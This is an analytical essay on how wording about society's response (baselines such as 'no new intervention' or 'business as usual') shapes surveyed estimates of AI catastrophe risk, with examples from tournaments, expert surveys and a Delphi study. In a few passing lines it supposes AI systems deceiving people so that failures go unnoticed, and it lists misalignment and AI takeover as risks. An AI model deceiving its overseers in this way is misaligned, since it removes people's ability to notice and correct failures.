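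MichaelA, who had queried the scope of Ord's estimates, answered the research question before Bensinger released the results. He put the chance at 2.5%, then raised it to 4% after reading the note about the huge effort. He found the note a little strange because he thought ten thousand researchers with 200 years would soon notice that the biggest remaining problems weren't technical and would turn to politics and moral philosophy. One of Bensinger's respondents similarly said that a world trying so hard on technical safety would probably also try much harder on governance, and wasn't sure how to allow for that.

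### Why comparing surveys doesn't help

Comparing surveys with different wordings rarely shows what respondents assumed. The discussion that followed Bensinger's results shows why. The survey of 75 people drew on many of the same organisations as Bensinger's at about the same time. Its question covered deliberate misuse of AI as well as accidents, so its estimates should have been higher. But its median was 10%, a third of the median for Bensinger's intentions question.

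People in the discussion suggested several reasons. MIRI employees, whose mean answer to the intentions question was 80%, made up 5 of the 27 people who told Bensinger where they worked, but only 1 of 43 in the other survey. This can't be the whole explanation, because the median among people who named another employer was still 26%. The other survey also had respondents choose from a list of probabilities, with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem normal. Some of Bensinger's respondents may have seen the online argument that led to his survey, in which he criticised a low estimate of AI risk.

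Another suggestion was that people avoid giving high estimates in public for fear of seeming strange. One commenter admitted doing this in conversation. MichaelA replied that earlier anonymous surveys had also produced lower estimates than Bensinger's, so privacy alone could not explain the gap. Different assumptions about society's response may have contributed, but the surveys differed in too many other ways for anyone to isolate the effect of those assumptions.

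### Reasons from the tournament

Each team in the Persuasion Tournament wrote a rationale summarizing the arguments its members had made for their forecasts. The rationales are useful here because the tournament gave prizes for good explanations. Hadshar quotes nine teams on the risk of an AI catastrophe or extinction.

In six of the nine teams, forecasters argued that people would protect themselves. Some expected that nobody would give an AI control of nuclear weapons, or that a human would always remain in the loop. Others expected safety research to keep growing, or the world's armed forces to resist an AI that tried to take over. In five of those six teams, forecasters also argued that companies and society might be unprepared, that safety research was falling behind, or that humans would react too slowly to an AI that had suddenly become much more capable.

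Regulation itself came up less often. Hadshar quotes two teams that cited it as a reason for a lower estimate and one that doubted it. In one of these teams, the optimists "on the whole seemed to think that regulation and control would develop" if AI became a risk, while the pessimists "did not seem to think that regulation was possible".

The members of that team seem to have read the question in the same way. Both camps considered whether governments would act, and their answers affected their forecasts. The pessimists thought regulation was unlikely, not that the question excluded it. On this evidence, the less worried forecasters tended to expect society to notice and correct problems, and the more worried ones tended to doubt it.

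The rationales don't reveal how much this mattered. They summarise the views of whole teams, so a reader can't match an argument to an individual's number, and a forecaster who took regulation for granted may never have mentioned it. Some participants took little care. In comments on Hadshar's post, one participant recalled people giving an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. Others may have relied on published figures. A commenter counted seven earlier forecasts and surveys in the material that participants received about AI risk, four of which gave exactly 5%. The list also included an estimate of 1 in 10, the same as Ord's. A forecaster who adjusted from Ord's number would have included his allowance for future efforts, perhaps without knowing it.

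### Sceptics and worried experts in 2023

The tournament's organisers followed it with an adversarial collaboration, a structured debate in which people who disagree work together to find out why. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people worried about AI, mostly safety researchers. In April and May 2023 the participants read background material, debated online and in video calls, and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

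The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the median estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics and from 25% to 20% among worried participants. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, a shorter account of the project, lists how adequately participants expected society to respond as one of the key drivers of disagreement. The others were how soon AI would far surpass humans, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, and whether killing everyone would remain difficult.

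At the end, the organisers asked each participant for the best three arguments on each side. Rosenberg and colleagues quote three of the eleven sceptics on society's ability to keep AI under control. One said that AI experts "understate the likely extent of guardrails", and another expected testing, security and restrictions to come before superintelligence. The sceptics also made arguments that don't depend on any response, saying that extinction would require many separate things to go wrong, that killing every human is hard, and that 2100 is too soon.

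Rosenberg and colleagues quote three worried participants who thought that competition or profit would lead developers to take risks. One of them called the leading AI laboratories reckless for neglecting straightforward safety measures. A fourth said that coordination across civilisation looked hard. The worried participants also understood the sceptics' expectation well. One summarised the sceptics' case as being that dangers would become apparent before they were critical and that people could deal with them then.

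The most direct evidence of a missing assumption comes from participants who changed their estimates. Six of the worried participants lowered theirs during the project, and three cited policy developments as the reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to react.

- One participant went from 60% to 30%, partly because a shift in public opinion had made it more likely that people would coordinate to slow or stop research.
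- Another went from 25% to 20% because the people who mattered were taking the risk more seriously than expected, although this participant's expectations had already been "fairly high".
- A third went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation. "I did not really include this as part of my original model," this participant wrote.

The participant who started at 25% had included a societal response from the beginning and had found it slightly stronger than expected. The one who started at 21% had answered the same question but left regulation out, and so had given something closer to a no-new-intervention figure. It's unclear whether this participant thought the question excluded regulation or had not considered it, but either way the two original answers estimated different quantities. However, the correction was only three percentage points, much smaller than the gap between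 the groups.

### What critics of the surveys infer

Critics of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI have argued that its answers mean little because of how the questions were worded. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says he declined to take part after reading the questions. He objected that some of them required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would eventually exist, which not every researcher accepts. He also doubted that most respondents had analyzed the risks carefully, and wanted more attention to policies that would reduce them.

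Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction, what the imagined AI could do or when it would arrive. Katja Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern.

Neither critic complains that the questions leave out society's response, but van Erven's objection is relevant. Someone who imagines dangerous AI in 2035 assumes governments have far less time to act than someone who imagines it in 2090. Two people who agree about how quickly governments work could therefore still assume very different responses. But this is an inference from the wording, van Erven is a single respondent, and the critics offer no evidence of what the thousands of others assumed.

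### Different readings or different beliefs

Even if all respondents take a question that states no societal response literally and give all-things-considered estimates, their answers could still differ widely because they disagree about how likely a response is, how much it would help, or how dangerous AI would be without one. This explanation fits the tournament rationales and most of the arguments from the adversarial collaboration well.

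Ann, from the earlier example, shows why the explanation is hard to rule out. She reports 20% because she thinks the question is about a world where society does nothing new. Suppose Dora agrees with Ann about the risk with and without a response, but is certain that no response will come. Dora allows for every possible response, as the literal question requires, and also reports 20%. The question writer can change Ann's answer by stating which response to assume. Dora has already answered the question as written, and readers need to know how likely she thinks a response is.

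The 2023 data allow a rough test. If the sceptics and the worried participants held the same beliefs but assumed different responses, their estimates should converge when both groups are told that a particular response has happened, at least if that response was the one they had assumed differently. Rosenberg and colleagues asked for such forecasts. The table gives the worried group's median first and the sceptics' second.

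| Response by 2030 | Chance that it happens | Risk of catastrophe if it happens | Risk of catastrophe if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI regulation, as defined for the project | 36% / 50% | 18% / 0.10% | 27.8% / 0.14% |
| The US government requires testing before deployment | 80% / 10% | 21% / 0.10% | 21% / 0.10% |
| An intergovernmental body including the US and China promotes AI safety standards | 25% / 15% | 17% / 0.10% | 22.2% / 0.12% |
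| An enforced international pause of at least six months | 5% / 3% | 9% / 0.09% | 21.8% / 0.10% |
| A theoretical solution to alignment that most people who have studied it accept | 5% / 5% | 2% / 0.10% | 23.8% / 0.10% |

The gap between the worried group and the sceptics hardly changes when both assume the same policy. The worried group's estimate is 180 times the sceptics' with AI regulation and about 200 times without it. Different readings of the question also seem unlikely to explain the gap on their own. If the two groups held the same beliefs, the sceptics would have to think an effective response at least 99.4% likely to get from 20% to 0.12%, but they gave regulation only a 50% chance.

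The worried participants thought mandatory testing far more likely than the sceptics did, but also thought it would make no difference, so their worry did not simply come from expecting governments to do nothing. Both groups put the chance of a theoretical solution to alignment at 5%. Such a solution would cut the worried group's risk estimate to 2% and leave the sceptics' unchanged, which suggests that the sceptics' low estimates rested on something else, such as the difficulty of killing everyone.

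These figures come from groups of only eleven members each, who spent only about ten minutes on most of the forecasts, though about an hour on the one about regulation. Participants did not estimate the risk if the response failed to happen, so Rosenberg and colleagues calculated it from their other answers. The researchers also believe that most participants treated each event as a clue to the state of the world in 2030. For example, governments might regulate AI because it had done something alarming, so the estimates may understate how much regulation would help by itself. Every response in the table also had to happen by 2030, but the sceptics may have been counting on safeguards that would come later or that no law would require.

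The two groups were chosen for their extreme disagreement, so the test is weaker evidence about ordinary surveys, where a factor of two matters. Adding one more wording to the split-ballot test described earlier could settle the question for those surveys. One third of the sample would answer a question that states no response, another third would be told to weight every possible response by its likelihood, and the last third would be told to assume no new intervention. If people already use the all-things-considered reading given to the second group, the first two groups' answers should match.

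If they don't, the means give an estimate of how many people assume no new response. Call the mean for the silent question S, the mean for the all-things-considered wording A, and the mean for the no-new-intervention wording N. If a share *m* of the people who get the silent question assume no new response and the rest allow for every response, then:

S = *m* × N + (1 − *m*) × A

With A at 12%, N at 20% and S at 14%, the share would be (14 − 12) ÷ (20 − 12), or a quarter. The formula works for means but not for medians, and only if worried people are as likely as others to choose each reading. It also ignores any third reading, such as that current efforts will grow on trend. If A and N were almost equal, the share would be impossible to estimate, but the choice of reading would hardly matter.

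If answers varied as much as they did for the Expert Survey's general extinction wording, such a test would need about 2,000 people per wording to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference between means, but only about 130 per wording to detect an eight-point difference.

A cheaper method is to ask people, after they answer a question that doesn't state a societal response, which response they had assumed. This would distinguish Ann from Dora if both remembered accurately. But someone who had assumed nothing in particular might choose a response on the spot, which would make respondents seem to have thought about it more than they had.

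## What does "no new intervention" mean, and how can a question define it?

Under one wording in the proposed test, respondents assume no new intervention. That phrase is too vague on its own. Governments, companies and researchers already act on AI risk, and what they do changes from year to year, so respondents would have to decide what counts as an intervention and when one counts as new. A question writer can settle this by stating a baseline, meaning the efforts that respondents should take as given. There are at least five possible baselines, and the same person could give a different probability under each.

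### Frozen effort, current law and the trend

The simplest baseline holds effort at today's level, but that could mean a fixed amount of money or a fixed share of spending. Suppose the world spends $1 billion a year on AI safety research and $100 billion on developing AI, and development spending then grows tenfold. One respondent keeps safety spending at $1 billion, so it falls from 1% of development spending to 0.1%. Another keeps it at 1%, so it rises to $10 billion. Both have held effort constant, but they are imagining futures in which safety spending differs tenfold. It is also unclear whether a promised increase, such as a government's announcement that it will double its safety budget next year, counts as part of today's effort or as a new intervention.

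A second baseline freezes the law. This is easier to check, since statutes are public and have dates. But "laws in force today" excludes a law that has already passed and takes effect next year, even though it will apply without further action. The effects of existing laws can also change. Regulators can write stricter rules under them, and a law that covers only AI systems above a set size will cover more companies as systems grow. This baseline also leaves open what companies and researchers do, so a respondent could assume that safety research grows a hundredfold.

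Under the third baseline, effort grows on trend, so the respondent has to choose a trend. If safety spending rose from $10 million to $20 million last year, adding $10 million every year gives $120 million after ten years, and doubling every year gives about $20 billion. Some actions have no trend to extend. If a company pauses its own training for the first time because a system alarmed its staff, one respondent might see a sharp change of course and another might see what they'd expect from a company with growing safety efforts.

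Any baseline that refers to "today" also shifts between surveys. Suppose a government passes a strict AI law between two waves of a survey. The law counts as a new intervention in the first wave but is part of the baseline in the second. The no-new-intervention figure could drop sharply even if every respondent had expected the law, while the all-things-considered figure would hardly move. Someone comparing the waves might conclude that experts had become more optimistic about the technology. Writing a calendar date into the question and keeping it in later waves avoids this problem.

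### "Without additional intervention by us"

A fourth baseline leaves out only the extra work of people who are motivated by the long-term risk from AI. AI Impacts used it in its 2019 interviews with researchers who were relatively optimistic about AI safety. In *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, Asya Bergal asked Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, how likely things were to go well by default, "without additional intervention by us doing safety research or something like that". Shah said it felt like 80 to 90%, and settled on 90%.

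That number then appeared with two other conditions. The summary above the transcript describes it as the chance that AI will not cause human extinction "by adversarially optimizing against humans", even with no additional intervention from "current longtermists", people who give great moral weight to the far future. *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, a post about the interview, shortened this to a 90% chance that AI systems will be safe "without additional intervention". The summary's version allows governments to regulate and ordinary engineers to fix problems, while the post's version seems to exclude both.

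A commenter on *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* set the three versions side by side and asked for a survey that would make estimates easier to compare. Shah replied that the summary's wording was the best of the three. He also advised against taking the number too seriously, because at another time of day, or with slightly different words, he might have said 80% or 95%. Those answers imply risks of 20% and 5%, a fourfold difference.

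The longtermist baseline still contains a large societal response. Shah's main reason for optimism was that AI will probably improve gradually, so systems will fail in smaller ways before they can fail catastrophically, and developers will correct the underlying fault. He also expected the institutions that build AI to be careful, since extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (Bergal, 2020) reports that two other interviewees, Adam Gleave and Paul Christiano, also said problems would be fixed as they came up. Gleave described a common feeling in the field that hundreds of times more people would naturally be working on the problem nearer the time. A respondent who shares that feeling can assume no extra longtermist work and still expect an enormous increase in safety research.

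Another of Shah's guesses suggests how much his estimate depended on this response. If AI went from below human level to far beyond it within a week, he put the chance of "doom" at 70% or perhaps more, about seven times that estimate. People would have almost no time to notice and fix anything. He trusted this guess less than his others because he found such a world hard to picture.

The baseline suits the purpose of the interviews. Robert Long, another interviewer, said they had in mind the claim that work on making advanced AI safer is extremely valuable. Someone deciding whether to join or fund that work wants to know what happens without it. The figure is less useful to a legislator, because it already allows for laws that legislators might pass.

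It is also hard to separate longtermists' work from everyone else's. If a longtermist researcher helps a senator draft an AI law, it is unclear whether the law belongs in the baseline. Gleave thought a few more safety researchers could achieve a lot by getting the rest of the field to pay attention, so much of their effect would come through other people. The word "additional" is ambiguous too, since it could mean that longtermists stop working or only that no more of them start. The 2021 survey of 75 people who worked on AI risk was clearer on this point, because it ruled out all further work by the movements it named.

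### As fast as technically feasible

The fifth baseline is that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts when AI will reach particular milestones, adopted it in August 2026. Under this assumption, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* when an AI will be so good at coding that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI. The median dates were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

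The forecasters explain in an appendix why they now state the assumption. Their earlier documentation had implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, such as a government stepping in. In practice they hadn't thought much about it, and some were explicitly assuming no such slowdowns. So a few forecasters working together on one model had been answering different questions under the same heading. They chose the fixed assumption because they thought it more informative than trying to estimate how likely various degrees of slowdown were.

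Readers could still misinterpret the result, because Lifland and colleagues call their final dates "all-things-considered". They mean that each forecaster has adjusted the model's output for factors the model leaves out, but the dates still assume that nobody slows development.

Taken literally, "as fast as is technically feasible" is so strict that one company pausing its own training for two weeks would break the assumption. The group's November post, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), used a looser phrase. It forecast that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". A two-week pause probably isn't substantial, but it's unclear whether a six-month pause by one company out of five would be. The same post calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international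 agreement, so the forecast assumes that this advice isn't followed.

It can also be hard to tell whether a slowdown is "deliberate". Halstead suggests in the August post that alignment might become the bottleneck on AI's usefulness for coding. A company that holds a system back until it reliably follows instructions might be doing so for safety or because the product isn't finished.

Speed leaves a bigger gap as a baseline for catastrophe questions because it does not limit spending on safety. One respondent could imagine frantic development with hardly any safety research, and another could imagine the same pace with a great deal.

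The table gives one unclear case for each baseline and some words that would settle it.

| Baseline | Unclear case | Words that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Effort frozen at today's level | Safety budgets stay the same while AI budgets grow tenfold | "Safety spending stays at its 2026 share of AI development spending" |
| Laws in force today | A law has passed but has not taken effect | "Count every law passed by 1 January 2027, whenever it takes effect" |
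| Effort growing on trend | A company pauses its own training for the first time | "Safety spending grows by 20% a year, and no company pauses training for more than a month" |
| No extra work by longtermists | A longtermist helps to draft a law | "Leave out laws that would not have passed without their help" |
| As fast as technically feasible | A company delays a system until it follows instructions | "A delay to make a product work properly is not a slowdown" |

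### The Harvard survey of March 2026

One survey added a no-intervention instruction to a well-known question. Attendees could answer the short, anonymous survey before and after a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026 by Nate Soares, the president of MIRI and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. About 180 people came, and Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, moderated and put counterarguments to Soares. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) analyses the 89 people whose before and after responses could be matched.

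The first question repeated the general extinction wording from the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Kestin and Soares added an instruction in brackets: "Assume that companies developing AI technology proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention." They also replaced the free-form answer with seven ranges, from "Under 5%" to "Above 95%".

Before the talk, the audience's median answer was in the 40 to 60% range, and the mean, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, was 50.5%. Among the AI researchers who answered the original wording in 2023, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. After the talk, the audience's median rose to the 60 to 80% range and the mean to 56.9%. The instruction was the same both times, so it can't explain that rise. Some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker.

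Kestin and Soares say the added instruction may have pushed the estimates up compared with the researchers' survey, but they can't say by how much because four other things also changed:

- The audience chose to attend a talk with an alarming title.
- Few of them were AI researchers. Just over half worked outside academia, and 15% were retired.
- They chose from ranges with labels attached, such as "roughly a coin flip" for 40 to 60%, instead of writing a number.
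- More than two years had passed, and AI had become much more capable.

Any one of these could account for a large part of the gap. The limit on how much two readings can change an answer gives a rough check on how much the instruction could explain. For the instruction alone to explain the difference between the means, the researchers would have had to allow for every societal response in their answers and think a completely effective response about 68% likely. That isn't impossible, but the effect of the audience seems a much more natural explanation for most of the gap.

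The organisers could have measured the instruction's effect with a split-ballot test. With the 129 people who completed the first survey, the test would have had a good chance of detecting a difference of about 11 percentage points if their answers varied about as much as the researchers' did in 2023, but it would probably have missed a smaller one.

The instruction leaves much open. "External" suggests governments, and perhaps courts, protesters and investors. It does not exclude what companies do themselves, so a respondent could assume that every company triples its safety budget or voluntarily pauses training. If a company pauses because it expects a law, reasonable people could disagree about whether the intervention was external. "Largely" allows some regulation without specifying how much. The instruction rules out strong government action but still allows many other efforts.

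### Two meanings of "if nobody responds"

Even a clear baseline can lead the same person to give two different estimates, because a society's response depends partly on how dangerous AI turns out to be. Learning that nobody responded is therefore evidence about the danger.

A conditional probability is the probability of an event among the possible futures in which a stated condition holds. To estimate the conditional risk of catastrophe without a response, a respondent considers only the futures in which no response comes and asks how often they end in catastrophe. An interventional probability is the probability of an event if someone imposed the condition from outside and left everything else as it is. To estimate the interventional risk, the respondent considers all the futures, including those in which people would have responded, and imagines that the response never happens.

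Suppose a respondent, Erik, gives a probability of 0.3 that aligning advanced AI is hard and 0.7 that it is easy. He expects a serious societal response with probability 0.8 if it is hard, because there will be alarming failures, and 0.2 if it is easy. If alignment is hard, the risk of catastrophe is 50% without a response and 20% with one. If it is easy, the risk is 2% without a response and 1% with one.

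It is easiest to count what happens in 10,000 possible futures:

| | Futures | Catastrophes as things are | Catastrophes if the response were withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, response comes | 2,400 | 480 | 1,200 |
| Hard, no response | 600 | 300 | 300 |
| Easy, response comes | 1,400 | 14 | 28 |
| Easy, no response | 5,600 | 112 | 112 |
| All | 10,000 | 906 | 1,640 |

The all-things-considered risk is 906 in 10,000, or 9.1%. The two rows without a response contain 412 catastrophes in 6,200 futures, so the risk given that no response occurs is 6.6%. The risk if a response were withheld is 1,640 in 10,000, or 16.4%.

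A response lowers the risk in every case, yet the risk given no response, 6.6%, is below the all-things-considered risk of 9.1%. This is because the futures without a response are mostly ones where alignment was easy. Alignment is hard in 30% of all futures, but in fewer than 10% of those without a response. When there is a response, alignment is hard 63% of the time and the risk is 13%, twice as high as when there is none. The all-things-considered risk is a weighted average of the 6.6% and the 13%.

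Under Erik's beliefs, responding to AI risk lowers it. The interventional figures are 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 1% = 6.7% if society always responded and 16.4% if it never did. Someone who compared only the conditional figures would wrongly conclude that responding doubles the risk. Similarly, hospital patients die more often than people at home because people go to hospital when they are ill.

The gap between the two figures depends on why responses happen. If a response were equally likely whether alignment was hard or easy, its absence would be no evidence of either, and both figures would be 16.4%. The risk given no response could also be the higher of the two. Bergal raised with Shah a common worry that AI systems will fail in ways people don't recognise, perhaps because the systems are deceiving them. If hard alignment led to hidden failures, responses might be rarer when they were most needed.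 Swapping Erik's two response probabilities, so that a response has probability 0.2 if alignment is hard and 0.8 if it is easy, raises the risk given no response from 6.6% to 32.3%, while the risk with the response withheld stays at 16.4%.

People hold mixed views of this kind about how hard AI safety is. In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Gleave gave about a 10% chance that it is very hard and a 20 to 30% chance that it will almost certainly be solved. Many people with such views probably also read "if" conditionally unless a question specifies another reading, as Rosenberg and colleagues believed most of their participants did.

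A long horizon makes the conditional reading more misleading. If Erik thought a longer period would raise the chance of a response from 80% to 99% when alignment is hard, and changed nothing else, his conditional figure would fall from 6.6% to 2.3%, because decades without any government action on AI would be strong evidence that AI had given governments no reason to act. His interventional figure would not change. Someone who thinks laws are vital might therefore give a reassuringly low answer to a question about the risk by 2100 "if no new laws are passed".

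A question writer who wants the interventional figure can add a sentence such as "Assume that nobody responds however dangerous AI turns out to be." The 2021 survey came close by specifying that nothing else important changed. For the conditional figure, the question can ask respondents to suppose they have learned in 2100 that no government ever acted. Respondents who expect danger to provoke a response should answer the two questions differently. Anyone who wants to combine the answers with the probability of a response needs to know which figure they have, because the law of total probability works only with the conditional one.

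### How climate scientists came to regret "business as usual"

Climate researchers have long called a baseline without intervention "business as usual", and the name has caused trouble. Many studies of future climate impacts use a scenario called RCP8.5, in which rising greenhouse gas emissions add 8.5 watts of heating per square metre of the Earth's surface by 2100. In *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario*, Hausfather (2019) notes that people often call this scenario "business as usual", which suggests that it is the likely outcome if society makes no concerted effort to cut emissions. Other researchers had criticised the scenario for assuming very high emissions and a dramatic expansion in coal use.

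Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions*, a comment in *Nature*, asked people to stop presenting RCP8.5, the worst case for warming, as the most likely outcome. The label "business as usual" had combined three ideas: a baseline with no new climate policy, a forecast that allows for the policies governments will probably adopt, and a high estimate of what would happen without new policy. RCP8.5 was the third, because it made a pessimistic assumption about coal. A reader who saw only the label couldn't tell which of these a study meant.

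Not every climate scientist welcomed the comment. Michael Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading*, complained that it resembled an earlier article by Hausfather, which had argued that business as usual would probably lead to about 3 degrees of warming rather than the 3 to 5 usually given. Mann wrote that a *Wall Street Journal* opinion piece had relied heavily on Hausfather's article while dismissing the need for rapid emissions cuts. Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy for people to drop the term "business as usual", as the last report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had suggested, but thought the change was "just not very substantive".

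People can misread AI risk estimates in the same way. If a newspaper reported Ann's 20% as a forecast, a critic could point out that her estimate was 12% when she counted every response and accuse her of exaggerating, although both numbers were right. Readers can make the opposite mistake with Ord's 1 in 6 by taking a forecast for an estimate that assumes no new intervention.

An abstract can state a condition in one sentence and omit it in the next. Kestin and Soares first say that their survey covered the risk "resulting from unimpeded AI development". Their next sentence leaves out that condition and gives the audience's median estimate of "existential risk from advanced AI" as 70%, the midpoint of the 60 to 80% range. A reader who copies only that sentence will present a baseline as a forecast. The Delphi study asked 272 experts about AI risks under "business as usual", the same label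 that caused the trouble over RCP8.5.

Schmidt's remark also applies here. Replacing "business as usual" with "no new intervention" would help little unless the question also specified what society does in the imagined future.

### A baseline in full

A question could define the baseline like this:

> Suppose that after 1 January 2027 no government adopts a new law, regulation or treaty on AI. Governments keep and enforce those adopted by then, including any that take effect later. Worldwide spending on AI safety research stays the same share of spending on AI development as in 2026. No company delays training or releasing an AI system by more than three months because of its possible dangers. Assume these conditions hold however dangerous AI turns out to be, so they are not evidence of how dangerous it is. What is the probability that AI causes human extinction before 1 January 2050?

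This settles most of the cases above. A law that has passed but not taken effect is part of the baseline, and a company may pause its own training for two weeks but not for a year. Longtermists' work counts up to its present share of spending, so nobody has to work out which researchers are longtermists. Telling respondents that the baseline reveals nothing about the danger makes the question interventional. The 2050 date limits the imagined inaction to 23 years, because respondents may find it hard to take seriously a world that ignores every warning until 2100.

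It does not fully pass the clarity test. A consumer protection law that covers all software, including AI, might or might not count as a law "on AI". Companies rarely have a single reason for a delay, so two people could disagree about whether a system was late because of its dangers or because it didn't work. "Safety research" also needs a definition, since making a chatbot follow instructions is ordinary product development too. Few respondents will know safety research's 2026 share of spending unless the question provides an estimate.

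Each repair makes the question longer, and people may skim a long question. A shorter version could hold only the law fixed and tell respondents to use their own best guess for everything else. It would no longer describe a world where nobody does anything more, but it would be much easier to check. Legislators might also find the resulting number more useful, because new laws are the part of the response they control. The number would need its own name, such as "risk with no new AI laws after 2026", because companies and researchers would still be free to respond.

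## What do paired scenario questions show, and what can be computed from them?

A question with a well-defined baseline yields one figure, which doesn't measure how much respondents think a response would help. Researchers can measure this by asking the same people a second question with the same event, date and answer format but a different response condition. Someone who is generally worried about AI will give high answers to both questions, so the gap between the answers mostly reflects what that person expects the response to achieve.

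### Two scenarios for 24 risks

The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* answered a pair of questions like this for each risk they rated. The paper reports a Delphi study, in which researchers question experts over several rounds, show them the group's anonymous answers and reasons, and let them revise their own. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the experts (79%) completed all of them.

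The study's 24 risks come from a taxonomy that sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists. These 24 range from toxic content and fraud to AI systems that act against human goals. Experts rated only the risks they said they had expertise in, so the number of ratings per risk varies from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for a lack of transparency in AI systems.

For each risk, experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The points on the top level are the expert's probability of catastrophic harm by late 2030. The researchers counted harm as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to things such as democracy and privacy. This threshold is much lower than human extinction. The researchers acknowledge that these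 harms may not be equally bad, and that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

Experts spread their points twice, once for each scenario. Under "Business as Usual", organisations and governments "continue their existing practices but do not implement additional AI-specific risk mitigations". Under "Pragmatic Mitigations", they "make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI". The table gives the panel's mean probability of catastrophic harm for five of the risks under each scenario. The last column gives the fall between the two scenarios as a share of the "Business as Usual" figure.

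| Risk | Business as Usual | Pragmatic Mitigations | Proportional fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities (AI that could cause mass harm, for example by designing weapons or deceiving people) | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks (people use AI to attack others) | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralization (AI concentrates power and wealth) | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Misalignment (AI acts against human goals or values) | about 17% | 9% | 47% |
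| Competitive dynamics (a race leads developers to release unsafe AI) | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

These figures are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities under Business as Usual runs from 16.9% to 26.4%. The researchers present the figures as summaries of the experts' beliefs, not measured frequencies, and warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. They also note that forecasting tournaments have produced much lower probabilities for 2030, between 0.01% and 0.35%. Those tournaments used stricter definitions of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths, which probably explains part of the gap.

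### What the experts expected mitigation to achieve

The experts gave every risk a lower chance of catastrophic harm under Pragmatic Mitigations than under Business as Usual. Under Business as Usual, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance. Under Pragmatic Mitigations, only five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralization. No risk fell below 5%. The estimate for dangerous capabilities was about 1.8 times as high under Business as Usual as under Pragmatic Mitigations.

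The experts expected the largest reductions, in percentage points, for some of the risks they had rated most likely to cause a catastrophe. The researchers suggest that these risks may be easier to reduce, that work on them may already be under way, or that a higher initial estimate may simply have more room to fall. They say the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

Power centralization and competitive dynamics start at similar levels, 18.0% and 16.6%, so room to fall can't explain why the first falls by 39% and the second by 58%. The experts seem to have thought that ordinary mitigation would do more to reduce the dangers of a race than to stop AI from concentrating power. One expert wrote that power centralization is hard to reduce because the companies that develop AI are also the best placed to gain from it. But the two groups of experts were not identical, and both estimates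 have wide confidence intervals, so the difference is only suggestive.

Some of the fall may also come from how the risks are defined. One of the 24 risks is "governance failure", which means that regulation and oversight don't keep pace with AI. A scenario in which governments make reasonable efforts to address AI risks already rules out some of that failure. The same is partly true of competitive dynamics, because a race is by definition less dangerous if the racers take precautions. For these risks, a lower answer under Pragmatic Mitigations may be weak evidence of whether any particular measure works. It would be cleaner to pair scenarios about society's response with harms that don't describe that response, such as deaths from an engineered disease.

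The pair also lets other researchers check whether their conclusions depend on the response assumed. *Unmitigated?* (2026) compares the AI risks that the world's largest companies acknowledge with the Delphi panel's estimates of severity. The main comparison uses the Business as Usual figures, on the reasoning that they describe what happens if companies don't mitigate the risks, which would fit with how few risks the companies acknowledge. The researchers repeated the comparison with the Pragmatic Mitigations figures and again found no clear relationship between how severe the experts thought a risk was and how often companies acknowledged it. The rank correlation was −0.26, with a confidence interval from −0.65 to 0.20.

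### A deliberately short description

The researchers chose not to describe the mitigations in detail, for instance by stating what percentage of GDP countries spend on them, because they feared anchoring, people's tendency to adjust their answers towards a number they have just seen. They also thought that even specialists would not know what such a percentage meant in practice. A detailed scenario would also have committed the experts to assumptions about future policy that they might reasonably dispute. But the researchers thought that with no description at all, some experts would imagine the best possible mitigation and others the worst.

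They admit that this brevity may have led experts to imagine different packages of policies, which adds noise to any comparison between the two scenarios. Before the survey, they had six people from AI research, policy and industry complete it while thinking aloud. These six took "pragmatic mitigations" to mean realistic measures for the near term, not ideal or worst-case ones.

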